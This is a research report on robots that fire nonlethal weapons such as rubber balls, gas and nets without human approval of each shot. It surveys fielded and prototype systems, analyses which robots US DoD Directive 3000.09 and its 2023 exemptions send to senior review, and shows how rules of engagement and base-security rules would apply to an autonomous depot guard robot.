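The army chose to limit the Hebron pilot to nonlethal munitions. VICE's *Israel Deploys AI Powered Turret in the West Bank* quotes a spokesman telling the newspaper Haaretz that the pilot did not include remote control of live fire. Smart Shooter advertises its aiming systems as making small arms more accurate and more lethal, so the army could lift that limit without waiting for new aiming technology.

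### Police robots with gas and nets

Police rarely arm mobile robots, according to *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), but police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. Built In's *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force Near You* describes a 2024 standoff in Texas, in which an armed man in a hotel room fired repeatedly at officers. A police team sent in a bomb-disposal robot, which released tear gas and pinned him down. Police normally operate such robots by remote control, and there is no sign that this one chose its target or decided when to release the gas.

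The strongest recent claims of autonomy concern a Chinese police robot, the RT-G, a 125 kg ball that rolls at up to 35 km/h. tech360.tv's *Chinese Police Test Amphibious Crime-Fighting Robot in Wenzhou* (2025) lists tear gas, smoke bombs, sound weapons and net launchers among its equipment. heise online's *Fighting crime* says the robot can recognise wanted criminals by their faces and then either call the police or incapacitate the suspects with its own weapons. If police had authorised the robot to incapacitate suspects itself and it had done so, this would be the missing example of a ground robot firing nonlethal weapons without human approval of each shot.

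The evidence for it is weak. Wang You, a researcher who worked on the robot, said that it could identify, track and capture enemies "after modular modification", according to Futurism's *Chinese Police Deploy Spherical Robot*. The police's version may not have had these functions. A report on the blog Kowatek infers from videos that the robot was remotely controlled and that autonomy would come later. But videos may not show how autonomous a robot is, because an operator may be steering a robot that aims by itself, or watching one that steers by itself.

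eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) repeats the claim that the RT-G can respond autonomously, and mentions footage of it chasing and knocking down suspects. But it concludes that the robot isn't proof that autonomous enforcement is ready for everyday use. That seems right. Knocking someone over on camera may be a staged demonstration, and in any case it doesn't reveal who chose the target.

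### Current American systems

The newest American systems automate most of the steps before the shot. Allen Control Systems makes Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount that it markets for shooting down drones. Bullfrog finds, identifies and tracks targets, then presents them to an operator for approval. TechSpot reports that the Marine Corps has awarded a $6.2 million prototype contract to put Bullfrog on a mobile air-defence system, and that company footage shows it switching from drones to ground targets.

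The company acknowledges that Bullfrog can target people but says it can't engage them without human oversight, because it has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous engagement. This suggests that the connection between aiming and firing already exists and that software blocks it. People could presumably change that software, though this might be difficult or need official approval. The company's description of its safeguard also comes without an independent test.

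CODiAQ is a four-legged robot that carries either a 40 mm grenade launcher or a 12-gauge gun. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports a $6.5 million American contract for 14 robots and 28 weapon modules, with live-fire training planned for October 2026 (*Чи готові автономні системи взяти на себе вогневу підтримку в сучасних конфліктах?*). One person controls the robot with a handheld device, while the robot walks and navigates on its own. Its sights detect targets and calculate the ballistics.

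The robot has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but these seem to apply to movement, since their stated purpose is to spare the operator from steering every step. The name stands for "Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped", and the government's programme manager stressed operator control. A person therefore probably fires the weapon, though the report doesn't say so directly. Nonlethal ammunition exists in both calibres, so the robot might be able to carry it, but the reported contract is for an armed combat system, not crowd control.

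It is clearer who controlled firing in DARPA's October 2025 trial at Fort Knox. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four ground vehicles searching for a simulated enemy after an operator received a tip and satellite images. One drove ahead as a scout while three waited behind. Another fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that all the movement and detection was autonomous, but the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

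The exercise was part of a programme on fast off-road driving, so it is much better evidence of progress in mobility than in deciding whom to shoot. It also did not involve nonlethal weapons. It suggests that a robot at the depot could soon cross rough ground to the fence by itself, while a guard still decided whether to fire.

### Able to fire, authorised to fire, and known to have fired

Several of these systems may be able to fire without approval of each shot, or could with modest changes. The SGR-A1 may have an automatic mode, and Bullfrog's maker says software prevents its system from firing automatically. MDARS could reportedly fire a warning shot and a second shot after a single command. These claims concern technical ability, and many are disputed or come from people with a commercial interest.

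An army can buy a gun with an automatic mode and forbid soldiers to use that mode, so authorisation is a separate question. No public order appears to allow a ground robot in service to select people and fire nonlethal weapons at them by itself. The closest example is a scenario by engineers at a university of China's People's Armed Police, which il Giornale describes second-hand in *"Zero contatto fisico"*. In the scenario, drones, uncrewed armoured vehicles and robot dogs put down a riot in a fictional city modelled on Taipei. The machines block the crowd, jam its communications and use mainly nets and tasers to seize people whom the system has already identified as agitators. Human supervisors stay elsewhere and set ethical limits instead of giving tactical orders.

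This scenario involves the kind of nonlethal autonomy this report covers, but it exists only in a journal article. It depends on machines that can tell a violent instigator from a panicking bystander in a dense crowd, which il Giornale lists among the unsolved problems. Some Western entrepreneurs also want less human involvement. Sankaet Pathak, whose company Foundation builds armed humanoid robots, would reduce it when a robot has less than a minute to act, according to *Armed robots are on the horizon*, a Washington Post report that The Spokesman-Review republished. He was talking about future combat, not a robot that already fires nonlethal rounds.

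The turrets at Al-Aroub and the police robot in Texas show that remote machines have used gas on people. A soldier fired the turrets, and the Texas robot almost certainly had an operator. A robot could have fired autonomously without anyone reporting it, because the people targeted can't tell whether a guard or a program released a gas canister. To confirm such a case, investigators would need the robot's firing log, or an official account of which mode it was in and who, if anyone, had approved the target.

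## What does United States policy require before a robot may fire by itself?

United States policy does not prohibit military robots from firing nonlethal weapons without human approval of each shot. But if a robot will fire at people, senior Pentagon officials must normally approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. These rules are in Directive 3000.09, which binds the Department of Defense but not police forces or the nuclear security agency that put patrol robots in Nevada.

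### Requirements for every weapon, lethal or not

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense adds more specific duties to this vague standard, and they apply equally to a rubber-ball launcher and a machine gun.

The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Tests of the depot robot would have to include intruders who throw a blanket over its cameras, as soldiers did in the Army's trials. The weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. For example, if a climber drops from the fence and runs into the staff car park, outside the strip where the commander allowed the robot to fire, the robot must hold its fire until a guard decides what to do. The robot's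 controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take, which the robot will take, and how to switch each function off.

The directive's glossary defines force against anyone whom the commander or operator did not mean to target as an "unintended engagement". Hitting a garrison soldier by mistake with a rubber ball would count, even if it only bruised him. The military has to reduce the risk of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out its mission, and the glossary specifies that this does not mean never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for setting minimum standards for reliability. The directive itself sets no maximum error rate, so if the depot robot hit one harmless person a year, the directive alone would not settle whether that was too many.

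The directive excludes mines and unguided munitions, but that is a weak argument for exempting a robot that fires rubber balls. A rubber ball is an unguided munition, since nothing steers it after launch. However, the exclusion applies to the ball, while the directive covers the weapon system that selects its target.

### The senior review

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

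Except in the largest programmes, formal development starts only after the preliminary design review, so a laboratory can build an early model without asking these officials, as the Navy engineers did with their paintball gun. Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. Marines could test an autonomous pepper-pellet robot in an exercise without the second approval, but they would need it to use the same prototype to guard a real airfield.

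At the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. They must verify that people can exercise judgment over the weapon's use, that lawyers have completed a preliminary review, and that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. At the depot, those people include the worker mending the wire and the soldier taking a short cut.

In the second review, the officials check the test results, the training of operators and the final legal review. They also have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unexpected ways, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or use. The military needs a new approval if it substantially changes the software, the mission, the setting or the kind of target. A robot approved for an empty desert depot might need another review before it guarded an embassy gate where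 crowds gather.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this limit, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The public can't check how strictly officials apply these requirements. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. A nonlethal robot could have passed, failed or never reached the review without outsiders knowing.

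A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some reason to doubt compliance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, which the fielding review is supposed to confirm for autonomous weapons. But the sample was small. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey is only indirect evidence about armed robots.

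### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d of the 2023 directive lists the weapons that do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or nonlethal, that have no mode intended for autonomous use.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, by engaging materiel targets. The attack must be "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, meaning that it leaves little time to react or involves more targets than the defenders could otherwise handle.
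3. Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply nonlethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets.

Only the exemption in 1.2.d(4) depends on the weapon being nonlethal, and it also requires that the weapon be non-kinetic and that the target not be a person. A rubber ball fired at a person fails both of these further requirements. A dazzler aimed at a person is non-kinetic but fails because of its target. A net fired at a drone has an allowed target, but it works by physical contact and so is probably kinetic. Jamming the drone's radio link meets all the conditions.

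Under the exemptions, whether the target is a person or equipment matters more than whether the weapon is lethal. A robot with a machine gun may shoot down drones attacking the depot without senior review, if an operator supervises it and the attack is time-critical. But a robot that fires rubber balls at people needs senior review even if a guard watches the video continuously.

The directive gives no reason for this, but a sensible one is that mistaking a worker for an intruder gets a person hurt, while mistaking a friendly drone for a hostile one usually destroys only a drone. This reasoning is less convincing near a town, where stray bullets or a falling drone may injure bystanders.

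For its pilot in Hebron, the Israeli army restricted the turrets' munitions rather than their targets. The American directive would treat these turrets as semi-autonomous and exempt them because a soldier picked each target. The exemption would also apply if they fired bullets.

A weapon exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing and a legal review. Officials must also document why the exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding.

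### Five robots under the directive

The table applies the directive to five robots, treating each as a new American military system with no earlier approval and no waiver.

| Robot | Senior review? | Deciding clause, 2023 | Result under the 2012 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires pepper balls by remote control | No | 1.2.c covers only autonomous weapons; 1.2.d(1) exempts semi-autonomous ones | No, 4.c(1) |
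| Same robot with an added autonomous mode | Yes | 1.2.c, including 1.2.c(1) on modified weapons | Yes, 4.d |
| Fires rubber projectiles at people autonomously | Yes | 1.2.c; no exemption fits | Yes, 4.d |
| Dazzles people autonomously | Yes | 1.2.c; no exemption fits | Yes, 4.d |
| Jams a drone autonomously | No | 1.2.d(4) | No, 4.c(3) |

The remote-controlled pepper-ball robot needs no senior review. Adding software that tracks an intruder and keeps the launcher pointed at him would not change that, as long as the guard selects him first.

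If engineers add a menu setting that lets the robot choose its own targets, the robot needs senior review, even if the setting is off when it arrives at the depot. Paragraph 1.2.c expressly includes weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and 1.2.c(1) includes modifications of weapons that were not previously autonomous. The commander can't avoid the review by adding the setting later, because the directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing such modifications unless they are specifically approved.

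A semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption if it has a mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously, but the directive has no test for what is "intended". Bullfrog, for example, has a software lock against fully autonomous engagement. The gun arguably has no autonomous mode if the lock is meant to be permanent, but arguably has one if the army buying it plans to remove the lock in wartime. The hardware is identical in both cases, so an inspector would need to see the army's plans as well as the gun.

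The depot robot with rubber projectiles fires without human approval of each shot. Its weapon is nonlethal, but the exemption in 1.2.d(4) doesn't apply because the force is kinetic and the targets are people. Giving a guard a stop button would make the robot operator-supervised, but the exemptions for supervised weapons, 1.2.d(2) and 1.2.d(3), cover only materiel targets. The commander's limits on hours, area and number of shots don't remove the need for senior review either, but she would want to show them to the reviewers as evidence about human judgment.

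The dazzler comes closer to an exemption. If the robot used it to blind a drone's camera, 1.2.d(4) would apply, because the force would be nonlethal, non-kinetic and directed at materiel. The exemption would not cover shining it in a climber's eyes. A car approaching the gate is less clear, because a car is materiel. But the light is meant to stop the driver from seeing, so the better reading is that the driver is the target and the robot needs senior review.

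The jamming robot is the only one of the five that may select and engage targets by itself without senior review. Paragraph 1.2.d(4) doesn't require an operator to supervise it. If the robot also carried a shotgun for drones, the shotgun would need another exemption because it is kinetic, such as the one for supervised defence of a base.

The Pentagon has recently sped up the remaining checks for weapons like the jammer. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons under which lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently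 unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version from November instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". These rules give officials a stronger incentive to approve a drone jammer, but not a robot that fires at trespassers, because the memorandum concerns drones.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of Department of Defense policy require senior officials to review a supervised robot that fires rubber balls at people, and allow them to approve it. The 2012 version exempted human-supervised weapons that defended occupied bases and crewed vehicles from this review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". That exception did not ban supervised weapons that target people, because paragraph 4.d let senior officials approve weapons outside the exemptions. The 2023 version reaches the same result by limiting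 the exemption to "materiel targets".

According to Inside Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the 2023 rewrite was "not a major policy change". The 2012 and 2023 texts support that claim for the five robots above, but the 2023 version widened the exemptions in other cases. In 2012, the exemption for defending vehicles and ships covered only those with crews, so a ground robot that shot down drones to protect itself would have needed senior review. Under 1.2.d(3) of the 2023 version, it no longer does if an operator supervises it.

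The 2012 text also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that, if the communications link failed, the weapon would not start selecting targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. The omission probably makes little difference to the need for review, since a robot designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode. But designers now have to work out from the definitions what a semi-autonomous robot must do when it loses contact.

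### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets the 90-day deadline for updating the directive. The memorandum also orders a yearly review but doesn't specify changes to the senior review or its exemptions. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for rigorous testing and systems people can control.

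Its definition of controllability suggests what might be acceptable. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and take corrective action as needed. A robot supervised by an operator could meet that definition without human approval of each shot. It would be harder for a robot to meet it with nobody in the control room, because nobody could correct the robot until after it had hit someone.

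The short deadline worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter of 12 June, he warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to accidents involving American troops, allies or local civilians (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He added that an adversary might try to cause such an accident by manipulating an autonomous weapon, if the accident could make the United States lose access to a foreign base. Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would protect civilians in host countries, and requested answers by 26 June.

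His letter does not single out nonlethal weapons, but the concern applies to them. If the depot were in an allied country and someone tricked its robot into firing rubber balls at local schoolchildren, the host government could demand that the Americans remove the robot or leave, even if nobody died. Reviewers who looked only at the expected injuries would underestimate the harm from that mistake.

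The Pentagon had already revised another document in April, its doctrine on how the armed forces choose what to attack. It did not publicly disclose the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future of targeting anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but also that reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal problems. The chapter calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the revised doctrine doesn't supply.

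In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it. The new doctrine's chapter about future warfare doesn't replace the senior review, so the depot commander couldn't use it as permission to switch on an unapproved robot.

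No updated directive appeared to be public as of November 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest version that people outside the Pentagon can use to judge these robots. The Pentagon could have updated the directive without announcing it, since it revised its targeting doctrine quietly. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which could contain rules that the public won't see.

If a new version does appear, small edits to the exemptions could change which robots need senior review. Removing "materiel" from 1.2.d(4) would let an autonomous dazzler target people without that review. Removing both "materiel" and "non-kinetic" would also exempt a robot that fires rubber projectiles at people. Removing only "non-kinetic" would exempt a robot that fires nets at drones, but not one that fires anything at people. The Pentagon could also keep the exemptions as they are and make the review faster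 or less demanding.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could limit the Pentagon's freedom to make such changes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would write the human-judgment requirement and the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish either by rewriting its own directive.

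The Senate draft also goes further than the directive in some respects. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, manual control as a fallback, and a way to stop them. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, which would help investigators establish whether a guard or a program had chosen the person a robot shot. A central database would collect failures and near misses. But the supervision requirement would not oblige anyone to watch the weapon, so a depot could meet it with a screen and a stop button in an unstaffed control room.

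The House committee's version, which it approved on 5 June, is less specific. It tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final bill's contents as unsettled.

The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. The same article reports that on 30 September Hegseth ordered preparations for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare, to be ready by October 2027. A day later, the acting Army secretary called for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. Any of these systems that are autonomous weapons will need senior review under the 2023 directive unless they qualify for an exemption or a waiver. Both that directive and the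 Senate draft give an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The office may have more autonomous weapons to test, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

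## How have rules of engagement dealt with weapons that fire by themselves?

Senior review determines whether the depot may have its robot, but rules of engagement (ROE) determine when the robot may shoot. ROE are orders that state when, where, against whom and with what force a military unit may act. Directive 3000.09, as quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, requires people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to follow the "applicable rules of engagement". Yet two detailed public sources, the US standing rules and an international handbook, have no visible rule for a robot that fires nonlethal weapons at people by itself. A commander would have to derive one from rules written for soldiers, ships and aircraft.

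### Who writes the rules, and why most are secret

National authorities approve rules of engagement (ROE), or an international body such as the United Nations does so for its own missions. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), drafted by four current or former officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, offers a model set that any country can adapt. It describes ROE as a mixture of law, policy and military needs. ROE can be stricter than the law but not looser. Some countries treat them as guidance and others as binding orders.

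In the United States, the secretary of defense approves standing rules of engagement for all forces, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders then add measures for particular missions. *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual from the US Army's legal school, describes the rules as a way to convey national policy to commanders who may be unable to reach higher authority. A robot that has lost its radio link is in a similar position to a lieutenant whose radio has failed, except that the lieutenant can work out what a rule was for when it doesn't quite fit the situation.

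Governments generally classify the rules of engagement for a real operation at the same level as the plan for it. In American practice, each mission measure has a number and a meaning. Neither is secret alone, but a message that contains both is confidential. The obvious reason for this secrecy is that an enemy who knew how close he could come before soldiers fired would come right up to that limit. The danger is greater with a robot, because it applies the same condition the same way every time.

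The public evidence consists mostly of doctrine, handbooks and old or partly censored orders. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, from the US Naval War College, is a guide for countries writing their own rules. The most useful order is the American standing rules of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages blacked out. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) notes that Army lawyers had already reprinted the unclassified parts. The Army's 2020 manual still cites the 2005 rules.

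### Hostile act and hostile intent

Under the standing rules, American forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. It includes force used directly to impede the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them, or the threat of force to impede the mission.

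Someone who throws a firebomb over the depot fence has committed a hostile act, and someone who stands outside holding a lit one has shown hostile intent. Someone who only climbs the fence has probably done neither, since trespassing isn't an attack. Read literally, though, the definition of a hostile act might cover a teenager who throws a blanket over the robot's cameras, because she is using force to impede the unit's mission.

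US forces decide whether an attack is imminent by assessing "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time". This standard is hard to apply to a robot that fires on conditions set in advance. A commander who sets the robot's limits at nightfall knows nothing about a person who climbs the fence at two in the morning. The robot's cameras record his position and posture, but they miss much of what a guard would consider, such as a fight outside a nearby bar. The rules don't expressly require a human to make the assessment. It "may be made at any level", which presumably means any level of command.

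Hostile intent is also hard to reduce to a list of actions. Cole and colleagues require both the capability and the intention to attack, and they warn that no checklist can settle the question. The American rules for sea and air operations likewise say that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. The Sanremo handbook gives examples, such as aiming a weapon, moving into an attacking position, or failing to respond to warnings, but says only that these may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances. Military doctrine therefore gives some support for treating the depot commander's test of two ignored warnings as evidence of intent, but not as proof.

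Once the proper authority has declared a group hostile, soldiers may engage its members for belonging to it, without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent. This kind of rule is easier to automate because the machine only has to identify the target. South Korea treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone as an enemy, which simplified the SGR-A1's task in the same way. A depot in peacetime has no declared enemy, and most of the people near its fence are harmless.

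Permission to use force in self-defence lasts only while the hostile act or hostile intent continues. The commander's order to stop firing whenever someone turns back is a reasonable way to build this limit into the robot, but it doesn't cover a man who has dropped his firebomb and is standing still with his back to the fence.

### Where nonlethal weapons fit

Escalation of force is a sequence of increasingly forceful measures, used as the situation allows. The Sanremo handbook lists typical options as presence, warnings, soft physical pressure, hard physical pressure, nonlethal weapons and lethal weapons. One purpose is to gain time, in the hope of avoiding deadly force.

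Soldiers don't have to try every option in order. If an attacker is about to throw a grenade, they may shoot him at once. US Department of Defense policy states that having nonlethal weapons creates no obligation to use them and no higher standard for using force. ALSSA's *Nonlethal Weapons (NLW)* (2025), which describes a tactical manual for the American armed services, calls them an "additional option" that complements lethal force. Marines were equipped with nonlethal weapons for Operation United Shield, the 1995 withdrawal of UN peacekeepers from Somalia. Duncan's *A Primer on the Employment of Non-Lethal Weapons* calls their general's decision to do this revolutionary.

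This policy is in some tension with the principle of using the least harmful option. Cole and colleagues warn that a soldier may face legal consequences for using an excessive option when a milder one could reasonably have removed the threat. The two positions are compatible if the standard stays the same while the means of meeting it change. A guard with only a rifle may have no reasonable alternative to firing it, but if she also has a sponge-round launcher, she may have one, depending on the distance and the time available.

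A robot fits this sequence less well than a guard does. The guard can take hold of a climber's sleeve or block his way, but the depot robot has no option between warning him over its loudspeaker and firing its launcher. However, the robot can often wait longer before firing. A guard may have to fire early because she is in danger, but if nobody is near the robot, a delay puts only equipment and supplies at risk.

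Irritants need separate permission in some operations. The standing rules for land operations list riot control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, separately from other nonlethal weapons and allow them only "as authorized by appropriate authority". The 2005 document includes a sample message in which a task force commander asks a higher command for permission to use pepper spray to protect personnel and facilities in a high-crime area.

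Executive Order 11850, which President Ford signed in 1975, requires the president's advance approval before American forces use riot control agents in war. The order renounces their first use except in defensive situations to save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war. A treaty also limits their use. Replacing the depot robot's rubber balls with pepper balls could therefore change who must approve their use, even if the robot, the fence and the software stayed the same.

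### Guards may follow a different set of rules

Soldiers who guard a base may not be operating under ROE. The 2005 document also contains standing rules for the use of force, which cover security duties at American military installations in the United States and abroad. Unless the secretary of defense directs otherwise, these rules would probably govern the depot robot on an ordinary night. The ROE would apply if enemy troops attacked.

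The rules for guards let them use nonlethal force that is reasonable under the circumstances to control a situation, carry out their mission or defend protected property. The person they use it against need not show hostile intent, so these rules justify firing a rubber ball at a trespasser much better than self-defence does. Applying them still takes judgment, because the force must normally be a last resort and the minimum necessary. If guards are two minutes away and the climber is sitting on the ground, the robot probably doesn't need to shoot him. Guards may also temporarily detain people who enter a secured area without permission, so a robot that can't detain a trespasser itself can call a guard to do it.

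The ROE are permissive, which means that commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has restricted it or reserved the decision. The rules for guards instead require the secretary of defense to approve any weapon or tactic they don't already allow. At least outside war, they allow nonlethal weapons that an armed service has approved and issued to the unit, so an approved launcher might qualify. But no visible passage allows a machine to fire it without human approval of each shot. On a strict reading, firing that way would be a new tactic that needs the secretary's approval in addition to the senior review.

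The Sanremo handbook is also restrictive. If ROE based on it do not mention an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. An allied officer could therefore read the lack of a rule on autonomous fire as a prohibition, while an American officer under the standing ROE could read it as permission. If they shared a depot, they would need to settle this before switching on the robot.

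The rules for guards prohibit warning shots within the United States, except to protect Navy vessels. The armed version of the MDARS patrol robot reportedly fired a pepper pellet at an intruder's feet as a warning before shooting at him. It is unclear whether such a pellet counts as a warning shot under these rules. If it does, the rules could have allowed a guard at an American base to shoot the intruder with a pellet but not to fire one at his feet as a warning.

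### Automatic air defences and mines

The best-known weapons that fire by themselves under military orders are air and missile defences. Horowitz points to two human decisions about the Phalanx gun, to deploy it and to switch it to automatic. These decisions limit its fire to a place, a period and a kind of threat, but nobody approves each burst.

The wording of this permission in American ROE isn't public. The released document has a heading for air defence measures, which subordinate commanders may use unless a higher authority withholds them. The measures are blacked out, and so are the conditions under which an area air defence commander may direct an engagement. Rules for automatic modes might be in those passages or in the orders of individual ships.

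The Sanremo handbook shows how a written rule could work. A senior commander can "retain" a rule, so that subordinates may use it only with that commander's positive approval. The approval can cover a single case, or it can last for a given period, area or mission. Drafters also fill in blanks marked "SPECIFY" with details such as weapon types, distances or conduct. The handbook leaves several numbers free in its group of rules on crowds and riots, and a drafter could use one for the depot robot. An invented example might read:

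*Rule 123. Forces may use (SPECIFY robot) to fire nonlethal projectiles without approval of each shot at persons in (SPECIFY area) during (SPECIFY hours) who have (SPECIFY conduct). This rule is retained by (SPECIFY commander).*

The robot, area, hours and commander are easy to fill in, but the conduct is much harder, and air defence is a poor guide to it. Under the standing rules, American forces are to consider whether an aircraft might be civilian, in distress, lost, hijacked or carrying a defector before they fire at it in self-defence. The counterparts at the fence are a repair worker, an injured person, a drunk, someone acting under threat, and an intruder who wants to surrender. But air forces can call the crew by radio, send an electronic query, dispatch a pilot to look or check flight plans, which people on foot don't file. Incoming missiles are also an easier case for air defenders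 because they have no crew and cannot surrender.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a similar distinction. They reject a single standard of human control for every weapon and argue that milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive systems, and for other weapons in very limited environments. The depot's robot fires only inside a narrow strip at night, which fits the limited environment they describe, but its targets are people.

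Military rules have dealt with mines and booby traps for much longer than with robots. The Sanremo handbook has separate series of rules for land mines, booby traps and naval mines. Nobody can approve the moment when a mine explodes, so people decide whether to lay it, where, and for how long. An unsupervised robot is similar, though it can give warnings, detect some differences between people and be switched off. The similarity is a concern because someone who steps on a mine has no chance to explain why they are there before it explodes.

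Official guidance accepts autonomy in weapons, but only in general terms. Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* reports that the 2022 American naval law manual added a section on autonomous systems. According to that section, the law of war doesn't prohibit autonomy in weapons that comply with the rules for all weapons. *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), proposes using rules of engagement to regulate military AI because existing international law gives no specific guidance on it. That is a sensible use of an existing tool if someone can write the conditions in a form a machine can apply.

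### Turning a checkpoint rule into machine conditions

Soldiers often receive a short card that summarises the rules of engagement in plain language. A card for a checkpoint might read: *Warn anyone who approaches without permission. Wait for them to stop. If they show hostile intent, fire a nonlethal round. Stop when the threat ends.* A soldier could learn these rules quickly, but a programmer would have to define every term before a robot could follow them.

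| Term on the card | What a sensor can measure | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | Distance, speed and direction | Whether the person is coming to the checkpoint or passing by |
| Without permission | Whether a badge or number plate is on a list | Whether someone with no badge has a good reason to come |
| Warn | Whether the loudspeaker played the message, and how loudly | Whether the person heard and understood it |
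| Wait | Seconds since the warning | How much time this person needs |
| Hostile intent | Movement, raised arms, some visible objects | Whether the person means to attack |
| Nonlethal round | Distance, and which part of the body is in the line of fire | Whether the shot is reasonable against this person |
| Threat ends | Whether the person has stopped or turned back | Whether they have given up or are only pausing |

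Even "wait", which looks like a job for a clock, is difficult. Suppose the robot gives its first warning when a person is 50 m away and may fire at 15 m. The person has 35 m in which to respond:

time to respond = distance ÷ speed

Someone walking at 1.4 m/s has 25 seconds before crossing the firing line, but someone running at 5 m/s has only 7. Two four-second warnings would take 8 seconds, so the runner would cross the line before the second one ended. If the programmer instead imposed a fixed wait of 10 seconds, the runner would cover the full 50 m to the barrier before the robot could fire. The people who approach fastest, who may be attackers or people running from an attacker, get the least time to understand the warning.

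"Hostile intent" is the hardest term to program. Programmers can replace it with something measurable, such as "crossed the line after two warnings", but this changes the rule. The soldier's card permits force against a threat, but the new test would permit it against anyone who disobeys. Disobedience might be enough under the rules for guards, which allow reasonable nonlethal force to protect property or control a situation, but it isn't enough for self-defence. The commander and her lawyers therefore need to decide which rule the robot will rely on before anyone writes the software.

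Some legal conditions depend on facts that a camera at the fence cannot detect. The rules for guards allow deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to stop the theft of "inherently dangerous" property, such as ammunition, and the commander on the scene may classify property this way. If two intruders behave identically at two depots, the permissible response could differ because one depot holds blankets and the other holds rockets. A robot can take this difference into account only if someone enters what the depot holds in advance and updates the entry when the contents change.

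Rules of engagement change with the mission. Under the standing rules, staffs must make sure that everyone uses the latest version, which for a robot means changing its settings as well as briefing its operators. A robot with outdated settings could keep enforcing a road closure after the commander had reopened the road, and fire at the first people to use it.

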